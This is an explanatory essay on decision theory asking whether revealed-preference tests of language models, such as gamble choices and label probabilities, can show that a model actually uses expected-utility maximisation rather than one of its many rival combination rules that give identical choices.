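# Do revealed-preference tests distinguish decision rules in language models?

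## Choices, beliefs, values and the rules that combine them

A revealed-preference test checks whether an agent's choices could have come from a particular decision rule, such as always picking the option it values most. Economists devised these tests for consumers, and researchers have recently applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model many small decisions, often between gambles, and check whether its answers are consistent with one another. When they are, researchers often describe the model as an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent scores each option by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest score.

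Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) ran a typical test in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They told models they were playing a choice game and offered them either a sure payment or a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens of play money and a 50% chance of paying nothing. They varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens and asked each of the eleven resulting questions 50 times, for 550 answers per wording. From these they estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model is indifferent between the payment and the gamble. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, roughly what one would expect if GPT-5.6 chose the gamble over 9 sure tokens but chose 10 sure tokens over the gamble. For GPT-5.6 Sol, reversing the order of the two options did not change the estimate. Mikaelson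 and colleagues conclude that newer models are steadier because they are more likely to "use expected value maximization as a decision procedure".

That conclusion is about the procedure a model uses, but the evidence for it consists of the model's answers. On a strong reading, the conclusion is true only if something in the model functions as values, something functions as degrees of confidence, and the model multiplies and adds them to reach its answer. On a weaker reading, the model only has to give the answers that an agent using this procedure would give. How far evidence for the weaker claim supports the stronger one is a question for decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values bear on choice, and stating it exactly requires a few definitions.

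### The parts of a decision

Suppose a host must book either her garden or the village hall for a party. The weather will affect how well each works, except in a storm, when nobody can travel, the party is cancelled and she gets her deposit back.

| | Sun (credence 0.5) | Drizzle (credence 0.3) | Storm (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | splendid party (utility 10) | damp party (utility 2) | no party, deposit back (utility 5) |
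| Hall | decent party (utility 5) | decent party (utility 5) | no party, deposit back (utility 5) |

The rows are the host's options, the columns are states, or ways the world might turn out that she cannot control, and the cells are outcomes. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how confident she is in a proposition, here that a given state will come about. A utility is a number that represents how much she values an outcome. She has a preference for the garden over the hall if she ranks it higher, and she is indifferent if she ranks them equally.

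Which option she prefers depends on both the numbers in the table and a combination rule, the rule by which credences and utilities (and perhaps an attitude to risk) determine her preference.

A lottery is an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities. The 20-token gamble is a lottery, but the garden party is not, because nobody has told the host the chance of rain. An experimenter who uses lotteries supplies the probabilities and has to assume that the subject adopts them as credences. With an option like the garden party, the experimenter must also find out the subject's credences.

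### Expected utility and risk-weighted expected utility

The expected utility (EU) of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = P(s₁)·u(A in s₁) + … + P(sₙ)·u(A in sₙ)

The garden's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6. The hall gives 5 in every state, so its expected utility is 5. A host who maximises expected utility therefore books the garden.

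Expected *value* maximisation, the procedure that Mikaelson and colleagues name, is the special case in which utility equals the number of tokens. An EU maximiser can have a different utility function. If her utility for x tokens is √x, so that each further token adds less than the last, the 20-token gamble has an expected utility of √20/2, which equals √5, and she will swap the gamble for any sure amount above 5 tokens. EU theory allows only this kind of risk aversion, in which an agent turns down fair gambles because extra amounts of the good matter less and less to her.

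The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates her objection with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one sure cup to a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but she would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large possible gain. Under EU theory, both must value the second cup less than the first, which seems false of the second drinker.

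Buchak (2014), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, lets the weight of an outcome depend on its probability and also on its position among the option's other outcomes. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), adds a risk function r to the credences and utilities. This is an increasing function from [0,1] to [0,1] with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. With an option's outcomes numbered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ:

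REU(A) = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of getting at least xᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to n

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, calls this a "worst-case-up recipe". The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least the agent can get. It then adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The garden's outcomes have utilities 2, 5 and 10. The chance of getting at least 5 is 0.7 (sun or storm), and the chance of 10 is 0.5.

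If r(p) = p, the sum is 2 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6, the same as before, so expected utility is the special case of REU in which the risk function leaves probabilities unchanged. If r(p) = p², the sum is 2 + 0.49 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 4.72. The hall still scores 5, because it has no steps up to discount. A host with this second risk function therefore books the hall, although she has the same credences and utilities as the host who booked the garden.

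When utility equals the number of tokens, the squared risk function gives the 20-token gamble a certainty equivalent of 0.25 × 20 = 5 tokens. The EU maximiser with square-root utility has the same certainty equivalent, so an observer could not use this figure alone to tell the two agents apart.

### Savage's theorem: from preferences back to credences and utilities

Both formulas start from credences and utilities, but an observer usually starts from choices. Leonard Savage proved the best-known result that starts from choices, a representation theorem, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A representation theorem shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as following a given combination rule, which in Savage's case is EU.

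Savage's theorem takes as input an agent's preferences over acts, his word for options. He treats any assignment of outcomes to states as an act, and the theorem needs preferences over all of them. The host must therefore have preferences over the garden, the hall, and acts that nobody could perform, such as one that yields a damp party whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) counts this among the theory's difficulties, since it is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences between impossible options.

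Savage's first axiom, ordering, requires that the agent can rank any two acts and that her rankings are transitive. If she likes the hall at least as much as the garden, and the garden at least as much as the restaurant, she likes the hall at least as much as the restaurant.

The second is the sure-thing principle, by which states in which two options have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. The storm is such a state in the party example. Suppose the deposit turns out to be non-refundable, so the storm outcome drops from 5 to 0 in both rows. The axiom requires the host's preference to stay the same. An EU host still books the garden, which now scores 5.6 against the hall's 4. The REU host with r(p) = p² switches from the hall to the garden, because the hall now scores 0.64 × 5 = 3.2 and the garden 0.64 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.28. She had preferred the hall because it guaranteed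 5, but without the refund neither option guarantees more than 0. REU maximisers can therefore violate the sure-thing principle, which EU maximisers never do.

The remaining axioms let bets reveal credences. If the host would rather win a prize if it is sunny than if it storms, this shows that she thinks sun more likely only if the weather doesn't affect how much she values the prize. A pair of sunglasses, for example, is worth more to her when the sun is out. So Savage requires that her ranking of outcomes be the same in every state that she does not rule out. The size of the prize must also not affect her judgement of the odds, so he requires that if she would rather bet on sun than on a storm to win a bottle of wine, she would also rather bet on sun to win a car. Finally, he requires that she prefer some acts to others, because her bets would reveal nothing if she were indifferent between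 all of them.

The last, more technical condition is that the states can be divided into events so improbable that attaching any outcome to one of them, however good or bad, would not overturn a strict preference. Repeated coin tosses would divide the states this way. This condition turns comparisons of confidence into exact numbers.

The result is a single probability function and a utility function such that the agent weakly prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The utility function is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. For example, doubling the host's utilities of 2, 5 and 10 and adding one to each gives 5, 11 and 21, but her preferences stay the same.

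An older theorem, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, does the same for lotteries, where the probabilities come with the options. It has four axioms, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against them. Lotteries also provide a way to measure utility. Suppose the host is indifferent between a decent party for certain and a lottery with a 3/8 chance of the splendid party and a 5/8 chance of the damp one. Under the EU rule, the decent party's utility is then 3/8 of the way from the damp party's to the splendid party's, as in the table. But this measurement depends on the assumed rule. An observer who assumed REU with r(p) = p² would infer from the same indifference that the decent party's utility is only 9/64 of the way up.

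### How a prompt stands in for a menu

Economists first used revealed preference to study choice without referring to inner states. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. In its strict form, the approach treats a preference as the pattern of choices itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice.

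If preference is just choice, as the strict form holds, then any agent that must choose satisfies completeness, the half of the ordering axiom that requires it to rank every pair of options. A language model whose instructions allow only the replies "A" and "B" will therefore rank any two things, but we learn little from this about whether it had ranked them before it was asked.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world to a model and asked it to reply with a single letter for the one it would prefer. The options form the menu, and the letter is the choice. An option can also be a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100. A model can answer the same question differently each time and may favour whichever option comes first, so they repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each one. From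 such data they concluded that larger models increasingly show "the hallmarks of expected utility maximizers".

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, go a step further and replace the letter with the probability of the letter. A typical question of theirs offers portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, against portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. Before a model writes its next piece of text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every piece in its vocabulary, including the labels "A" and "B". A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

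P(A) / P(B) = exp((score of A − score of B) / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At τ = 1, a lead of one point gives A odds of about 2.7 to 1. As τ approaches zero, the model chooses the higher-scoring label every time. Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as a utility index. They read it directly from models with public weights and estimate it from repeated answers for the others.

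This data is more detailed than what economists get from shoppers, but the index applies to the label of a whole option. It shows which portfolio scores higher and by how much, without showing which credences and utilities produced the difference, or whether the model weighted them as EU requires, as REU requires, or in some other way.

It is less obvious who the chooser is for a language model than for a shopper, because a model can answer as a cautious pensioner in one prompt and a day trader in another. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since the axioms of rational choice concern a single decision-maker. He would count it against a model if its answers changed when the same problem was reworded. He also points out that Savage's theorem requires preferences over every conceivable act, which no experiment can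 collect, and that some of the axioms have no content for a finite set of options. Researchers therefore rely on conditions designed for finite data, such as the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) for choices from budgets.

Whether passing such a test would make a model an expected utility (EU) maximiser depends partly on what credences and utilities are. Realists hold that credences and utilities are real states that help to cause choices, so a model could give every answer an EU maximiser would give without being one. Constructivists hold that credences and utilities only summarise a pattern of choices, so a model whose whole pattern fits the rule is an EU maximiser in the only sense they recognise.

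## What representation theorems prove and what they leave open

Savage's theorem assigns exactly one probability function to any agent who obeys his axioms. But a complete set of preferences reveals what the agent believes only if she combines her credences and utilities by the expected utility rule. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that unless we assume this rule, the same preferences also fit credences that break the laws of probability.

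Pettigrew (2014) argues in *Buchak on risk and rationality II* that no representation theorem can be evidence that an agent uses a particular combination rule, because the theorist chooses the rule before proving the theorem. The proof then shows that some credences and utilities would produce the agent's preferences under that rule.

Savage proved that only one *probability function* reproduces the agent's preferences *under the EU rule*. Calling this function "unique" tends to obscure both restrictions. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) show that David Christensen's argument that rational credences must be probabilities fails because it drops the first restriction. Christensen required that someone who is more confident of B than of A should prefer to stake a prize on B. He took the representation theorem to show that only one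 credence function meets this requirement for a given set of preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that many functions meet it, but only one of them is a probability function.

Their example replaces each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2. The party host's credences of 0.5 for sun, 0.3 for drizzle and 0.2 for a storm become 0, about −0.57 and −0.75. The order stays the same, but the new function breaks all of the probability axioms. The formula is just the odds on an event minus one, so sun, with odds of 1 to 1, gets 0.

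### Squaring the total, the credences or both

Suppose the host works out each option's expected utility, squares it and picks the option with the larger square. The garden scores 6.6² = 43.56 and the hall scores 25. The larger of two non-negative numbers always has the larger square, so if none of her utilities is negative, this host makes the same choices as an EU maximiser with the same credences and utilities.

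With negative utilities the two rules can disagree. An expected utility of −3 is lower than one of 2, but its square is higher (9 rather than 4). The host can fix this by adding a constant to all her utilities, which raises every option's expected utility by the same amount. Adding 3 turns −3 and 2 into 0 and 5, whose squares are in the right order. EU theory allows the shift because the zero point of utility is arbitrary. A single constant works for every option if the utilities have a lower bound, as they always do when there are finitely many outcomes, but no constant is large enough if utilities can fall without limit.

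An agent who squares the total without shifting her utilities makes choices that an observer could distinguish from an EU maximiser's. She is indifferent between sure outcomes with utilities 3 and −3, since both score 9. A fair coin flip between them has an expected utility of 0, so it scores 0 and she ranks it below either outcome, which no EU maximiser would do.

The host could instead square her credences before multiplying them by the utilities. Suppose two states have probabilities 0.64 and 0.36, and her credences in them are 0.8 and 0.6. Squaring her credences gives the probabilities, so her scores are exactly the expected utilities, even though her credences add up to 1.4 and are therefore not probabilities. An observer who assumes the EU rule will infer that her credence in the first state is 0.64, while one who assumes the squared-credence rule will infer 0.8, and none of her choices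 will favour either conclusion.

The match with EU requires her credences to be the square roots of probabilities. If she squares her original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the garden scores 0.25 × 10 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.04 × 5 = 2.88. The hall scores (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) × 5 = 1.9 if she counts the three kinds of weather separately. But the hall has utility 5 whatever the weather, so she could also treat the three as one certain event, and then the hall scores 1² × 5 = 5. Her choice therefore depends on how finely she divides the states. To avoid this, the squares of her credences must add up as probabilities do.

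In the literature, the name "EU²" refers to a rule that squares both quantities inside the sum. Pettigrew defines it as:

EU²(A) = c(s₁)²·u(A in s₁)² + … + c(sₙ)²·u(A in sₙ)²

He derives a counterpart of Savage's theorem for it as a simple corollary. If an agent's preferences obey Savage's axioms, then exactly one credence function whose squares are probabilities, together with a suitable utility function, yields those preferences under EU². For the party, the new credences are the square roots of the old ones, about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. The new utilities are about 3.16 for the splendid party, 2.24 for the decent one and 1.41 for the damp one. The garden still scores 6.6 and the hall 5. (Negative numbers have no real square roots, so this construction too needs utilities that are bounded below.)

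Taken at face value, the EU² host differs from the EU host in both belief and desire. She is more confident of sun, and she places the decent party 47% of the way up from the damp party to the splendid one, compared with 37.5% for the EU host. Pettigrew concludes that Savage's theorem is "agnostic" between the two rules. He credits EU² to Zynda, although Zynda's own rival to EU works differently.

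### A recipe for rival rules

Zynda's rival stretches and shifts the probabilities instead of squaring anything. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, gives a proof that it matches EU. Let the agent's credence in an event be c = 9p + 1, so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. If she put these numbers into the EU formula, her preferences would change. But suppose that for each event she multiplies credence by utility and then subtracts the utility once:

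Σ (c·u − u) = Σ ((9p + 1)·u − u) = Σ 9p·u = 9 × EU

Multiplying every option's score by 9 does not change the order of the options, so the agent ranks them as the EU maximiser does. But her credences are not additive. Her credences in sun and in drizzle are 5.5 and 3.7, which sum to 9.2, while her credence in sun or drizzle is 8.2. To get her credence that one or other of two mutually exclusive events will happen, she has to add her credences in each and subtract 1.

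The affine rule, as Elliott calls it, still has credences that lie on a straight line when plotted against probability. He shows with another rival that this is not essential. Let c = 10^p, so that credences again run from 1 to 10 but along a curve. The agent now raises each credence to the power of the utility and multiplies the results:

Π c^u = Π (10^p)^u = 10^(Σ p·u) = 10^EU

Ten to a larger power is a larger number, so the ranking is again the same as EU's. This agent multiplies credences and never adds them, so her credence in sun or drizzle is 3.16 × 2.00, or about 6.31.

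| Combination rule | Credences in sun, drizzle and storm | Garden | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.6 | 5 |
| EU² (credences and utilities squared) | 0.71, 0.55, 0.45 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Affine | 5.5, 3.7, 2.8 | 59.4 | 45 |
| Multiplicative | 3.16, 2.00, 1.58 | about 4 million | 100,000 |

Elliott gives a general recipe for making such rivals. Choose any one-to-one function φ, meaning one that never sends two probabilities to the same number, and let the agent's credence in each event be φ(p). Then write a combination rule that undoes φ inside the sum:

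Σ φ⁻¹(c)·u = Σ p·u = EU

If the resulting formula is awkward, we can apply any increasing function to the total without changing the order of the options. For the affine rule, φ⁻¹ subtracts 1 and divides by 9, and multiplying the total by 9 gives the formula above. For the multiplicative rule, φ⁻¹ is the base-10 logarithm, and we then raise 10 to the power of the total. For the squared-credence rule, φ takes square roots.

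The function does not even have to preserve the order of the probabilities. If φ(p) = 1 − p, the host's numbers for sun, drizzle and storm are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which measure her doubt that each will happen. If she weights each utility by one minus her doubt, she books the garden.

There are as many rivals to expected utility (EU) as there are one-to-one functions, and all of them agree with EU about every possible choice. Asking more or better questions therefore cannot distinguish them from EU. Even if a language model answered every question about lotteries exactly as an EU maximiser would, its answers would also fit every rival.

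In *Great Expectations* (2003), Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern generalized expected utility so that credences and utilities need not be numbers, and any suitable operations can replace multiplication and addition. They proved that every preference relation has a representation of this kind, whether or not the agent is rational.

Any preferences can be represented as maximising generalized expected utility. Suppose the "credence" in an event is the event itself, and the "utility" of an outcome is the outcome itself. Suppose also that "multiplying" them means pairing them, and "adding" means collecting the pairs into a list. The generalized expected utility of a garden party is then the list "splendid party if sun, damp party if drizzle, deposit back if storm", which describes the option itself. If we compare these lists in the same way the agent compares the options, we have represented her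 preferences, even if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. We therefore learn nothing about an agent from the fact that she maximises generalized expected utility. A representation is informative only because of the restrictions a theorist puts on it.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the accuracy of a representation

Meacham and Weisberg describe an agent whose actual state of mind differs from the one that Savage's theorem yields. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and then a blow to the head gives him all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain course of action would endanger Irene Adler, and he places a high value on her being in danger, yet he prefers and takes the course that keeps her safe. Because his preferences have not changed, Savage's theorem still yields his old credences and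 utilities, which no longer describe him.

The theorem alone does not show that nobody could be in this condition. Meacham and Weisberg accept that someone might rule it out by holding that beliefs and desires are too closely connected to preferences to diverge from them so completely, but they point out that this adds an assumption about psychology. They call the assumption Representation Accuracy. It states that if an agent's preferences have a unique representation as maximising expected utility, the agent has the credences and utilities in that representation.

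Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is either unsupported or trivial. If it is an empirical claim, it is about agents psychologists have never studied, because experiments have found that people reliably violate the axioms, for example by reversing their preferences. Agents who satisfied the axioms might be EU maximisers, but they might also have probabilistic credences and use a different rule, or have no numerical credences at all. Meacham and Weisberg compare the claim to the suggestion that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. There are no perfect utilitarians to examine, so we have no evidence for or against that suggestion.

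Representation Accuracy could instead be true by definition, if "credence" and "utility" just mean whatever numbers the theorem yields. But it would then imply nothing about confidence or desire in the ordinary sense. The advice to maximise expected utility would also be pointless, since anyone who had credences and utilities in this sense would already be following it.

Even if a language model passed every test of coherence, which no agent studied by psychologists has done, this would not help us infer the internal states that produce its preferences. Meacham and Weisberg make the point with a cash machine, which can be represented as a human bank teller who never tires, though this gives us no reason to think that it is one.

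A cautious researcher might therefore claim only that a model behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg discuss a similar claim about people and think it makes the theorem redundant, because it only repeats that the preferences satisfy the axioms. This seems slightly too harsh for an evaluator, who may want a compact description for predicting further choices. But the affine and multiplicative rules would predict the same choices, so successful predictions do not help to choose between them.

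In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Alan Hájek and Lina Eriksson imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent between all things. He has no preferences that could reveal his credences, but he can still think rain more likely than snow. They conclude that we should treat credence as a basic concept rather than define it through preferences. A constructivist will reply that she does not understand what the monk's credences are supposed to be. The dispute therefore depends on whether credence has other roles, such as recording evidence or explaining surprise, that would let us attribute it to someone who never prefers one thing to another.

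### An argument for the EU rule that does not need the theorem

If a representation theorem cannot favour EU over EU², another kind of argument might. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defends EU against Buchak's rule, and in the earlier post he offers an argument for EU that draws on the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Its first premise is that an agent ought to prefer the option whose utility she estimates to be higher. For example, someone who wants only wine, and as much as possible, ought to take the bottle she thinks holds more. The second premise is that her estimate of any quantity ought to be its average over the possible states, weighted by her credences. Together, these premises imply that she ought to rank options by their expected utility.

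A theorem of de Finetti's supports the second premise. He treated a credence as an estimate of a quantity that is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. He measured the error in a set of estimates by summing their squared distances from the true values. He proved that if an agent's estimates are not weighted averages of the true values across the possible states, with the same weights for every proposition, some other set of estimates is closer to the truth in every state.

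For instance, suppose a prize has utility 10 if it is sunny and 0 if it is not, and the host has credence 0.5 in sun but estimates the prize's utility at 8. Her error is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 if it is sunny and 8² + 0.5² = 64.25 if it is not. With a credence of 0.797 and an estimate of 7.97, her error would be lower in both cases, at about 4.16 and 64.16. The new estimate equals 0.797 × 10, as the premise requires.

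This argument concerns how an agent ought to combine her credences and utilities. It does not establish how a particular person or language model actually combines them, since agents do not always do what they ought to.

The argument also depends on the scale used for credences. It penalises a credence for its distance from the truth value, 1 or 0, so it counts against a host whose credence in sun is 0.71 when the EU host's is 0.5. That is fair if the two hosts differ in how confident they are. But 0.71 on one scale and 0.5 on the other may express the same degree of confidence, as 68 °F and 20 °C are the same temperature. If so, we should convert the number before measuring its distance from the truth, and the criticism no longer applies.

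### Whether the rivals are one psychology in different notation

The comparison with temperature suggests a reply to all the arguments so far. If the affine and multiplicative rules only redescribe the EU maximiser, then having them as rivals is no more of a problem than having both Fahrenheit and Celsius scales for temperature.

Hájek had asked why we should prefer the probabilistic representation of an agent to Zynda's. In *Arguments for—or against—Probabilism?* (2008), he discussed the reply that the choice is only a convention. His answer, which he called flat-footed, was that a non-additive function is not a probability function, and probabilism is the view that rational credences are probabilities.

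Elliott thinks this answer works only if there is at most one correct way to put numbers on an agent's credences, a view he calls numerical realism. Credences are states of a person, perhaps patterns of connection between her neurons, and probability functions are mathematical objects we use to describe them. Zynda's function breaks the probability axioms, but it may still describe the same state. We would not say that someone with "50% confidence" in sun differs from someone with a credence of 0.5, even though percentages go up to 100 and probabilities only to 1.

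Zynda considers all the credence functions that could produce an agent's preferences when combined in some way with some measure of value, and counts only what they have in common as a real feature of the agent's beliefs. He argues that they share only their ranking of events, which makes degree of belief a "purely ordinal notion". On this view, it still makes sense to require that an agent be more confident of a tautology than of a contradiction, for example, but not that her credences add up to 1.

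Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. If only the order is real, the host can think sun more likely than a storm, but there is no fact about whether she thinks it *much* more likely, or whether she is more confident of it than someone else is. They think psychology needs such facts. People decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because the difference in confidence is much smaller.

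Differences of this kind also affect which bets people take. A neighbour whose credences in sun, drizzle and storm are 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 ranks every event, and every combination of events, in the same order as the host, so on the ordinal view they have the same beliefs. Suppose each can choose between a prize with utility 2 if there is a storm and a prize with utility 1 if there is drizzle, with nothing otherwise. If both follow EU, the host takes the storm bet, since 0.2 × 2 is more than 0.3 × 1, and her neighbour takes the drizzle bet, since 0.01 × 2 is less than 0.49 × 1.

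Elliott's own view, structural realism, keeps the magnitudes and also accepts that the affine and multiplicative rules describe the same psychology as EU. He explains it with length. Rods of 2 and 3 metres, laid end to end, measure 5 metres. On a scale that records a length of m metres as 10^m, the rods measure 100 and 1,000, and together they measure 100,000, which is their product. This scale is unfamiliar, but it loses no information. On the ordinary scale addition represents the joining of rods, and on the new scale multiplication does. It would be a mistake to conclude that addition means nothing on the metre scale because the other scale does not share it, and Elliott thinks Zynda makes this mistake about credences. (He allows that Zynda may have meant something weaker than the view that others have drawn from him.)

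When we change the scale for length, we also have to rewrite any law that mentions length. Hooke's law gives the force needed to stretch a spring as F = kx, where x is the distance stretched and k is the stiffness. A spring at rest has x = 0, which the new scale records as 1, so the old formula would wrongly give it a force of k. If we record force on the same kind of scale, the correct law for the same spring is that the new force equals the new distance raised to the power k. Similarly, a credence of 3.16 in sun makes no sense in the EU formula, but it plays the same role in the multiplicative formula as 0.5 does in EU.

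Elliott compares whole theories to avoid constructivism, the conclusion that any two descriptions with the same preferences are equivalent. EU theory allows any credences to occur with any utilities. A rival with the same number of parts counts as the same theory only if one fixed function converts credences and another converts utilities, each number by number, and the converted pair always yields the same preferences as the original. The affine and multiplicative rules meet this condition, because 9p + 1 and 10^p convert anybody's credences, whatever their utilities are. Elliott does not discuss EU², but his recipe covers the squared-credence version, and taking square roots of utilities is also a fixed conversion if no utility is negative.

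On this view, a number such as 0.71 describes an agent's confidence only together with a combination rule. The host who squares her 0.71 credence in sun is as confident as an EU host with a credence of 0.5. An EU host with a credence of 0.71 is more confident than either. Researchers who compare credences from two studies would have to check that both studies assumed the same rule.

Structural realism also separates the combination rule from how an agent reaches a decision. Elliott notes that multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results is only one way to produce the relation that EU theory describes. An agent that stored 10^p for each probability p and multiplied powers would have the credences, utilities and preferences that EU theory attributes to it, but would reach its decisions by different arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues could therefore be right that newer language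 models fit expected value maximisation but wrong that the models use it as a procedure.

Structural realism seems the most plausible position for a realist, because it explains why nobody regards a bookmaker who thinks in odds as having a strange kind of belief. It makes EU² and its relatives harmless, but some rivals fail Elliott's test. Rank-dependent rules, such as Buchak's, add a risk function that can vary independently of credences, and state-dependent utilities let an outcome's value vary between states. Elliott counts both as different accounts of the agent's mind from EU, even where they produce the same preferences.

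## When expected utility and risk-weighted utility give the same choices

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) and expected utility (EU) give the same choices from some menus and different ones from others. REU starts from an option's worst outcome and discounts each improvement by a risk function r. Suppose Agent A maximises EU, and her utility for a sum of money is its square root. Agent B maximises REU, his utility equals the sum of money, and his risk function is r(p) = p².

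Suppose each option is a prize of x with probability p and otherwise nothing:

A's value = p × √x

B's value = p² × x = (p × √x)²

B's value is always the square of A's. Neither value is ever negative, so the two agents rank all such options in the same order. For example, an 80% chance of 100 is worth 8 to A and 64 to B, while a 50% chance of 196 is worth 7 to A and 49 to B. Both agents therefore choose the 80% chance.

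Even if Mikaelson and colleagues had varied the prize and the probability in their 20-token gamble, they could not have distinguished a model that chooses like A from one that chooses like B. If an agent has utility x^a and risk function p^k, her ranking of these options depends only on the ratio a/k, so all such agents with the same ratio make the same choices. The ratio is 1/2 for A, for B, and for an agent with utility x² and r(p) = p⁴, who values each extra token more than the last but discounts probabilities below 1 very heavily.

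### A lottery with two prizes

Both agents now choose between a sure 50 and a coin flip that pays 100 or 25. A's expected utility for the coin flip is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is her utility for a sure 56.25, so she takes the coin flip. B values the coin flip at 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 43.75 and takes the sure 50.

If the lower prize were zero, both agents would value the lottery at 25. Raising that prize to 25 increases A's valuation more than B's, because the first units of money matter most to A. For a coin flip between a larger prize x and a smaller prize y, A's certainty equivalent exceeds B's by √y × (√x − √y)/2. When x is 100, this gap reaches its maximum of 12.5 at y = 25.

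An agent who refuses the lottery is not A, but she could still be an EU maximiser with a different utility function. To show that B is not an EU maximiser of any kind, an observer needs more of his choices. Three indifferences are enough. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of 100 at 1, and suppose that B maximises EU:

- B is indifferent between a sure 25 and a 50% chance of 100, so u(25) = 0.5.
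- B is indifferent between a sure 43.75 and the coin flip for 100 or 25, so u(43.75) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
- B is indifferent between a sure 43.75 and a 66.1% chance of 100, so u(43.75) = 0.661.

No utility function can give 43.75 both values.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known choices of this kind in 1953. Imagine that someone draws one ticket from a hundred, and that the prizes are in dollars:

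| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | nothing | 5 million | nothing |
| L2 | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| L3 | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| L4 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

Most people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. An REU maximiser can share these preferences. Let r(p) = p², and let nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2:

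L1 = 0.1² × 2 = 0.02

L2 = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

L3 = 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901

L4 = 1

An EU maximiser with the same utilities prefers L1 to L2 (0.2 against 0.11) but also L3 to L4 (1.09 against 1). Changing the utilities does not help, as a short piece of algebra in *Risk and Tradeoffs* shows. If an EU maximiser prefers L1 to L2, then after we subtract 0.89 × u(nothing) from both sides,

0.1 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing) > 0.11 × u(1 million)

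If she prefers L4 to L3, then after we subtract 0.89 × u(1 million) from both sides,

0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.1 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing)

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are.

An REU maximiser can have both preferences only if r(0.11) − r(0.1) is less than 1 − r(0.99). The left side is the weight given to raising a 10% chance to 11%, and the right side is the weight given to raising a 99% chance to certainty. For an EU maximiser, both weights are 0.01. With r(p) = p², they are 0.0021 and 0.0199, so the increase to certainty gets more than nine times as much weight.

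Meeting this condition does not guarantee the usual pattern. If r(p) = p², and the utilities of nothing and 1 million are 0 and 1, the pattern appears only when the utility of 5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99. Agent B's utility for 5 million is 5, so he chooses L1 and L3, as does Agent A. The Allais choices therefore do not distinguish A from B, although the coin flip for 100 or 25 does. A language model that avoids the Allais pattern might still follow Buchak's rule with utilities outside this range.

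### The axiom that fails and the axiom that REU keeps

The usual pattern violates the sure-thing principle. L1 and L2 have the same outcome on tickets 12–100, and so do L3 and L4. The two choices differ only in what that shared outcome is, and by the principle this should not matter. (The corresponding axiom for lotteries is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.)

REU theory replaces the sure-thing principle with two weaker conditions. The first fixes the agent's probabilities, and the second fixes her risk function. The second applies only to comonotonic options, whose outcomes put the states in the same order from worst to best. L2 and L3 are not comonotonic, because ticket 1 is better than ticket 12 under L2 and worse under L3.

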